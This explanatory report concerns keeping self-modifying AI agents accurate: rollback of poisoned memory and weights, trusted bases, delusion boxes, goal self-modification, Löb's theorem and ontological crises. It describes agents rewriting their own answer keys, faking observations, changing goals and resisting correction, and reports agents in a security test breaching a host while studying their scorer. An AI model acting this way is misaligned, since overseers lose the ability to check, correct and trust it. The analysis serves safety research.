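| 1 | An attacker changes Supplier A's delivery time from 9 days to 2 | Undo |
| 2 | A program reads the delivery time and changes the reorder level from 90 to 20 | Undo |
| 3 | A manager updates Supplier A's address | Keep |
| 4 | A clerk enters 9 days from the goods-received log without using the old figure | Keep |

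The repair undoes the malicious transaction and any transaction that read a value it had damaged, directly or through other transactions. Transaction 4 overwrote the damaged value without reading it, so the 9 days it entered should stay. Restoring the whole database to its state before transaction 1 would also lose the new address.

The method needs a record of what each transaction read, which an ordinary recovery log usually doesn't contain. A database can collect this record exactly, but software tracking a language model has to infer which notes the model used. A database program also gives the same result when it runs again on the same data, whereas an agent repeating its work may make a different plan. Agents can therefore use the logic of database recovery, but with weaker guarantees.

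### Reversing changes to the weights

If engineers saved a model's weights before a bad edit, they can restore them exactly. They can also save only the edit, as SelfWrite does. A rank-one edit to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix takes 10,000 numbers to store, while the full matrix takes 25 million. If the edit is the most recent one, subtracting it restores the old weights, apart from rounding error.

Subtracting an earlier edit is harder, because later edits took it into account. Suppose a simplified model gives each supplier's delivery time as a single number, and 60% of any change to Supplier A's figure leaks into Supplier B's and vice versa, as in the earlier example with two keys. The model starts with the right answers:

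| Step | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 days | 4 days |
| A false edit changes A to 2 days | 2 | −0.2 |
| An engineer notices the error about B and edits it back to 4 days | 4.5 | 4 |
| The engineer subtracts the false edit | 11.5 | 8.2 |

The false edit lowered B by 4.2 days, so the engineer's correction had to raise it by 4.2. Removing the false edit leaves that correction in place, so B is now 4.2 days too high, and both answers are wrong. In general, if the false edit is ΔW₁ and a later edit set the output for key k₂ to v₂, subtracting ΔW₁ changes that output to v₂ − ΔW₁k₂. The later fact stays intact only if ΔW₁k₂ is zero, which means the false edit never affected it.

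A safer repair is to restore the weights from before the false edit and recalculate each later edit. That may be slow after 1,000 edits. The method of Liu and colleagues could help, since it reproduces a joint calculation from the original weights. An engineer who kept the key and target for every edit could in principle repeat that calculation with the false edit left out.

Even this doesn't help if the model's later training data was false. A model that believed "2 days" might have written training examples about a 20-unit reorder level and then learned from them. The engineer would have to find and replace those examples before repeating the training. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yu that the effect of removing data depends on the order of the training stages. To match a model that never saw the data, engineers would need the full training history.

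Some edits destroy information. Fan and colleagues gave their model a tool, W − αuuᵀW, that multiplies the matrix's contribution along the direction u by 1 − α. If α is 0.5, doubling that contribution restores it, but if α is 1, the contribution becomes zero and restoring it requires a saved copy.

If nobody logged an edit, engineers can try to infer it from the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues traced ROME edits this way, and reported reversing up to 94% of them by removing the strongest parts of the edited matrix. But a model's general abilities also depend on those parts, so removing them may do some harm. Reversing an edit also brings back any mistake that the edit had corrected.

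A belief learned in ordinary training can't be removed by subtracting a single edit. Unlearning methods instead train the model further to suppress unwanted material while preserving its other behaviour. Zhao and colleagues compared several of these methods on an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. LUNE, the method they chose, suppressed 86.4% of the invalid material and kept 93.4% of the adapter's usefulness. Retraining on the remaining data suppressed 91.8% and kept 96.2%, but took 8.4 times as much computation.

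The researchers also tested whether a system needs to repair both its weights and its store:

| Repair | Later actions that used invalid information | Invalid material suppressed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

The first column counts only information from the store, so its zero doesn't mean the model had stopped relying on information in its weights. Repairing only the store or only the weights left most of the problem in the other. Unlearning only suppresses the false answer, so the model still has to learn the right one.

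### Orders that have already gone out

If the warehouse placed two orders in the month it relied on the false delivery time, it has lost €1,260 in sales, and correcting the agent's memory won't recover them. When the agent has ordered too much, the warehouse may be able to cancel the order or return the goods for a fee, which software engineers call a compensating action. Ding and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that pairs the steps of a plan with such actions, but nobody can write one for every effect. The agent should also store the notes it relied on with each order, so that the manager can find the affected orders when a note turns out to be false.

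Rollback can cause new damage outside the system. If an engineer restores the agent to its 1 March state, it no longer has a record of the order it placed on 3 March and may place it again. Ding and colleagues report a 2026 study by Zheng in which agents wrote slightly different requests after a restoration, so the receiving system treated them as new. Zheng's remedy is to record irreversible actions and reuse their recorded results during a replay. The warehouse's log of orders and payments should therefore stay outside the checkpoint, so that a rollback doesn't erase its latest entries. Wang and colleagues let their agent repeat such actions only when a tool can reset or compensate for them.

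Corrections need the same protection. Suppose the agent corrects "2 days" to "9 days" on 10 April. Anyone who can make the system restore its 1 April copy can bring back the false note without having to write it. An old copy may also contain a permission that the manager has since withdrawn. Engineers can reduce both risks by keeping a separate list of corrections and withdrawn permissions and applying it after every restoration. The backups also need protection, because the operating-system tests showed that an attack can destroy any backups the agent's account owns.

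### How rarely researchers have studied rollback

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of some kind in 27, all from 2025 or later. Among the works from 2026, 9.5% had one. The total includes mechanisms that restore the agent's internal state, undo part of a task, or reverse an effect on the outside world, and the researchers believe this total almost certainly overstates how many works can do the last of these. The counts also depend on how the researchers searched and classified, and they cover research papers, so they don't show how many commercial products can restore an earlier state.

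Ding and colleagues also report finding no work that measured how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. That is hard to reconcile with MemoRepair, which they cite and which reports how many records it rebuilt and the resources used. But in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly found little evidence on repairing the descendants of a bad record, or on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. They point out that one success proves an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the false information could take effect again. The repeat test that Wang and colleagues used covers one of those places, because the fresh agent answered a single question and then stopped.

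## When the system can change its own checks

Gates, detectors, logs and backups protect a system's knowledge only while they are sound, and a system that can edit everything can edit them too. Suppose the warehouse agent has write access to its probe set, which includes a question about Supplier A's delivery time. The answer key gives 9 days, but the agent has read the web page advertising 2 days and believes it. The key looks out of date, so the agent changes it to 2 days. From then on, the gate accepts notes that assume two-day delivery and rejects any note that restores the correct figure. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the agent treats the key like any other record that conflicts with its beliefs.

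A second check could protect the answer key, but then something has to protect the second check. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) repeats an earlier observation that anyone building a Gödel machine would have to choose between an endless series of evaluators and one that the builder simply declares fixed. Existing systems have a fixed part. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but not the benchmarks used to judge the result.

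Perrier also uses algebra to describe what happens without a fixed part. Let U be an update and D the operation with which the system tells its states apart, such as sorting notes into true and false. UD − DU is zero when the order of the two makes no difference. If the update rewrites the answer key, the order matters, because the old key marks "2 days" as false and the new one marks it as true. Whatever the system builds from D generally inherits the problem. For a self-description that applies D twice,

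UD² − D²U = (UD − DU)D + D(UD − DU)

which is zero only if the terms on the right vanish or happen to cancel. The agent's report that 98% of its notes are accurate is a description of this kind, and it means little once the agent has changed how it measures accuracy. The theorem comes from a preprint still under review, and it doesn't show how often such changes occur or how much harm they do.

### What a trusted base must contain

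The usual answer is a trusted base, meaning the parts of the whole arrangement that the system cannot alter. The warehouse would need at least these:

| Part | What could happen if the agent could change it |
|---|---|
| Log of raw observations | It deletes order 4417, the only evidence of the 9 days |
| Answer keys and grader | The gate approves the false delivery time |
| Program that carries out the gate's verdict | A rejected note takes effect anyway |
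| Checkpoints and list of corrections | Nobody can restore the true figure, or a rollback brings the false one back |
| Write permissions | It gives itself access to everything above |

A missing part can make the others useless. A perfect grader doesn't help if the agent can save notes without calling it.

The base should also be small, because the agent can't repair any flaw in it. If each part has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that gives the agent access to the base, the chance of at least one such flaw is 18% with 10 parts and 64% with 50.

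A capable agent may work hard to reach the base. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A self-modifying system whose changes must pass a scorer could have a similar reason to study it, though these agents were not rewriting their own knowledge.

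Even a base that nobody can breach tests only what its designers thought of. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that an update can pass a control and still violate a requirement that nobody wrote down. Success on one task also doesn't justify using an update more widely. The warehouse agent's rule for small orders, for instance, might pass every test and then do harm when the agent applies it to large ones.

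### When the system knows more than its grader

A fixed grader can hold back a system that has learned more than the people who wrote the answers. Suppose 10 of the 500 answers in the gate's key are wrong. A system that knows all the right answers scores 490, while one that has also learned the key's mistakes scores 500. The mistakes hardly matter while the system still has hundreds of other questions to improve on. Once it gets the other 490 questions right, it can raise its score only by learning the key's mistakes.

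The designer can avoid much of this by fixing the checking procedure but not the answers. The trusted base might contain the rule "compare the predicted arrival date with the goods-received log" but no figure for the delivery time. If Supplier A opens a new depot and the time drops to 4 days, a check against the log will confirm the new figure, whereas an answer key that still listed 9 days would reject it. This works for anything a log records, but not for a judgement such as "Supplier A is honest", where the grader has to rely on somebody's opinion.

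People outside the system can also revise the base when it becomes outdated. But they may not understand what the system has learned, and if they ask it to explain, they are relying on the system they meant to check. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about self-modifying agents, favours research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes but is general enough to let the rest become very powerful. The reader suggests that this might make good behaviour easier to prove. Nobody has shown how general the fixed part can be before it also becomes hard to verify.

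### Whether a system has reason to stay accurate

A trusted base would have less to do if capable systems protected their own accuracy. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gives a reason to expect something close to this. By a drive, Omohundro means a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
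2. It can model its own operation and predict what a change to itself would do.
3. It judges the predicted results by the goal it has now.
4. A later version with a different goal, or with a faulty measure of success, would achieve less of the present goal.

Omohundro therefore expects almost all systems to protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption, though he discusses some exceptions that would have reason to change their goals.

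The argument extends to beliefs only where the system's goal depends on their accuracy. An agent whose goal is to keep shelves full needs the right delivery time, so it has a reason to keep that figure accurate. It has almost no reason to protect Supplier A's postcode, and it might let a thousand such facts become inaccurate.

The agent will also protect a mistaken belief if it thinks the belief is accurate. If it is certain that delivery takes 2 days, it will expect a correction to 9 days to cost €70 per order in surplus stock and to gain nothing. A drive to protect its world model would lead it to resist the correction. An agent that allowed for some chance of being wrong would have a reason to check the delivery time first.

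### Agents that falsify their own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents that would choose to deceive themselves. They are versions of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable explanation of its observations. Each agent can program a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can replace incoming data with anything the agent chooses. At the start, the box passes all data through unchanged.

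| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible explanations of the world it can rule out | Avoids constant use, since its own signals teach it nothing about the world |

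The reward-seeking agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring the box is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

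P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, this is 67%. The goal-seeking agent needs a much lower probability because it halves the value of success for every step it has to wait. If honest work takes ten steps and faking the result takes one, 1 in 512 is enough.

Tampering damages the agents' world models to different degrees. The reward-seeking agent can falsify only its reward, so it can keep learning about the world from its other observations while ignoring its task. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer learn about the world. If the warehouse agent earned reward for correct forecasts, it might likewise stop ordering and correctly predict every day that nothing will arrive.

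Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. Such an agent has reason to stay accurate about anything that could shut it down, but it may also stop exploring, because a single dangerous experiment could end it.

These arguments are informal, and Ring and Orseau call them "statements" to distinguish them from theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists, and they argue the knowledge-seeking case only for an agent that already knows how its environment works.

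One reply is to define the goal in terms of the world the agent infers from its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach, which Bill Hibbard set out in 2012. If the warehouse agent wants full shelves and knows that it has faked the stock count, its model will still show empty shelves, so faking the count gains it nothing. This works only if the model is accurate, but according to the paper, an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself.

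### Judging the future by present goals

An agent that can edit itself might rewrite its goal instead of using the box. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that changes its goal from winning games to one that every situation satisfies perfectly. Whether it enters the command depends on how it evaluates its future.

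Suppose the warehouse agent scores 0.8 a day for keeping the shelves full. If it changes its goal to "every day scores 1", it will neglect the shelves and score 0.1 a day by the old goal. Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, so a constant daily score adds up to ten times that score in total.

| Agent | How it evaluates a plan | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
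| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how the change will affect its actions | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse them. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original goal. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the second and third premises, that the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal.

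In both of their models, the agent can change its goal or its way of choosing actions but not its beliefs, and they assume that these changes don't affect what it expects to observe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover changes to beliefs, though the reasoning probably extends to them. An agent that judges a future outcome by what it will believe then could write "all shelves are full" in its notes, while a realistic agent would foresee that the shelves would still be empty. The theorem also doesn't cover the delusion box, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Their chess agent wouldn't change its goal, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

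Realistic agents have drawbacks too. They resist correction if their designers gave them the wrong goal. They may also remove their tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers the score they expect. They can then get stuck with a false model of the world. The warehouse agent might cancel its random checks of old records because each one costs money and most find nothing. An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit formula for its goal, so its designers can't look up which of the three kinds it resembles. They would have to test what it does when it can falsify a record.

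### Why a system cannot fully vouch for itself

Even a system that wants to stay accurate has difficulty justifying trust in its own reasoning. Suppose it accepts only what it can prove in a formal system, and write □φ for "the system can prove φ". Full self-trust would mean that it could prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ, so that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove □φ → φ for some statement φ, it can also prove φ itself. The argument goes as follows:

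1. Construct a sentence S equivalent to "if the system can prove S, then φ". Gödel's methods make this possible.
2. If the system could prove S, it could also prove that it had done so, and from these two it could prove φ. The system can check this reasoning, so it proves □S → □φ.
3. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □S → φ.
4. But □S → φ is what S states, so the system has now proved S. It can confirm that it has, which gives □S, and φ follows.

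If a system can prove that its own proofs of "1 + 1 = 3" would be correct, it can also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

This matters when a system approves its successor. Suppose the warehouse agent wants to hand over to a new version that acts only on what it proves. The agent can't check every future proof in advance, so it needs to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can't prove this unless the system is inconsistent. The agent could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system, whose reliability it can prove, but that successor would have to use a still weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts with 100 levels of strength can approve 100 generations in this way, and the last can't approve another.

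Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but present them as only a partial solution. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

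Too much trust causes a different failure, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox. Suppose the warehouse agent has to call Supplier A at some point to check the delivery time. It reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure somebody calls, so it doesn't need to call today. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever calls.

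### Trust in one's later beliefs

Probabilities allow a weaker kind of self-trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner qualifies as a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader could exploit any kind of mistake the reasoner kept making, so the reasoner has to learn from its mistakes.

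It isn't enough for the reasoner to expect its probabilities to stay the same on average. It could give a statement a probability of 50% while being certain that its later self will get the answer exactly backwards. The average would then still be 50%, but the reasoner would have no trust in its later self at all. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore looked for a condition like this:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

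The longer version of *Logical Induction* (2016) gives an example of a reasoner that currently thinks a statement φ is unlikely. If the reasoner learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it should raise its current probability for φ to at least 95%.

As written, the condition fails for some statements that refer to the reasoner itself. Let φ be "my later probability for this statement will be below 95%". If the reasoner learns that its later probability is above 95%, it knows φ is false and should give it a probability of about zero. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by making the condition take effect gradually over a narrow range, say from 95 to 96%, so that the reasoner doesn't learn exactly whether its later probability exceeds 95%. They prove that, with this change, a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs.

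The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has a good limit on how long that takes. They also describe their algorithm as inefficient and unable to make decisions. For a self-modifying system, the more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only later beliefs that the same algorithm reaches after more thought, so it gives no reason to trust a later self that runs a rewritten algorithm. The reasoner also learns from proved statements whose source the theory takes as given, and that source plays much the same role as a trusted base.

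Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter in practice. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, objected that almost any kind of learning is self-modification, so existing algorithms already modify themselves all the time without proving anything about their successors. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but the warehouse agent can compare its successor's forecasts with actual deliveries, which doesn't require a proof. The theorem also allows a stronger outside system to prove that a weaker one is reliable, which is another argument for keeping some checks outside the system.

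### When the categories change

A check can also fail without tampering when the system changes the categories it uses to describe the world. Suppose the warehouse agent has a note that Supplier C delivers in 6 days. It then discovers that Supplier C has two depots, one that takes 3 days and one that takes 9, and replaces the note with one for each depot. The probe set still contains the question "How long does Supplier C take to deliver?" with the expected answer "6 days". The agent now answers that it depends on the depot. The grader marks this wrong, so the agent's knowledge looks corrupted even though it has improved.

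Chemistry went through a similar change in the late 18th century. Many chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and that charcoal is rich in phlogiston because charcoal leaves so little ash. Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning materials instead take up oxygen from the air. Suppose a probe set from that period had 40 questions about phlogiston and 60 about the results of weighing. A system that believed in phlogiston might get all 40 phlogiston questions and 30 of the weighing questions right, and score 70. After switching to oxygen, it might get all 60 weighing questions right but none of the phlogiston questions. Its score would fall to 60, although it now predicted twice as many weighing results correctly.

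*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies the same difficulty for goals. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. When an agent adopts a new ontology, a goal defined in terms of the old one may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal means.

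De Blanc proposes matching the two models by what they predict the agent will observe. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns the corridor has five positions. A program searches for a translation in each direction, so that either model can stand in for the other when predicting moves and observations. It measures the remaining mismatch much as self-distillation measures the gap between student and teacher.

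The best of ten searches matched each end of the new model's corridor with the same end in the old model. It matched the new second position with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the new middle position about equally between those two old positions. The goal carried over because the right-hand end had an exact counterpart. A probe question such as "Are you in the second position or the third?" would no longer work, because it has no right answer for somebody in the middle.

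### Comparing predictions instead of vocabulary

In the warehouse, the gate can apply the same idea by testing both versions of the agent on how well they predict when each order from Supplier C will arrive, rather than checking the agent's wording against an answer key. The old version predicts 6 days and is wrong by 3 days every time, while the new version gets every date right. A betting gate like TRUST, with half its wealth at stake and no correction for reuse, would accept the new categories after eight such orders. If the agent had instead changed the note to "Supplier C delivers in 2 days", its forecasts would miss by 1 day or 7, for an average of 4, and the gate would have reason to reject the change.

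For the chemists, weighing would have served the same purpose. Heating 100 grams of mercury gently in air until it has all turned to red powder produces about 108 grams of powder. Oxygen explains the gain. A metal that had given off phlogiston should have become lighter, unless phlogiston had negative weight, as some of its defenders suggested. Predictions don't always settle the matter so quickly. Copernicus's model of the planets was at first hardly more accurate than Ptolemy's, so a gate that required better predictions might have rejected it.

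The test also depends on observations staying comparable. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors never change and leaves the problem of new sensors open. If the warehouse agent redefined "delivered" to mean that the supplier had sent the goods, its forecasts and records would both shift, and it would seem accurate even if the shelves were empty. The goods-received log should therefore record plain events, such as when somebody scanned a box. Somebody other than the agent should also choose what it forecasts. Otherwise it could choose only easy cases, much as the prediction-seeking agent does with its delusion box.

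De Blanc considers avoiding the translation problem by defining the agent's goal purely in terms of its observations, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because people care about what happens in the world, and an observed reward is only a proxy for that. Such a goal also brings back the risk that the agent will use the delusion box. A goal defined on the agent's model reduces that risk but needs translating whenever the model changes. His translation method works only for small models with a fixed number of states, and he describes it as ad hoc and impractical for large ones.

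Some old questions will have no counterpart in the new categories, and somebody has to decide whether to rewrite or drop them. If the agent decides, it can also drop the question about Supplier A's delivery time and give its changed categories as the reason. To guard against this, a person can require the agent to name an observation that the old model's answer predicted, which for Supplier A is the day the goods arrive, and then test whether the new model predicts it at least as well.
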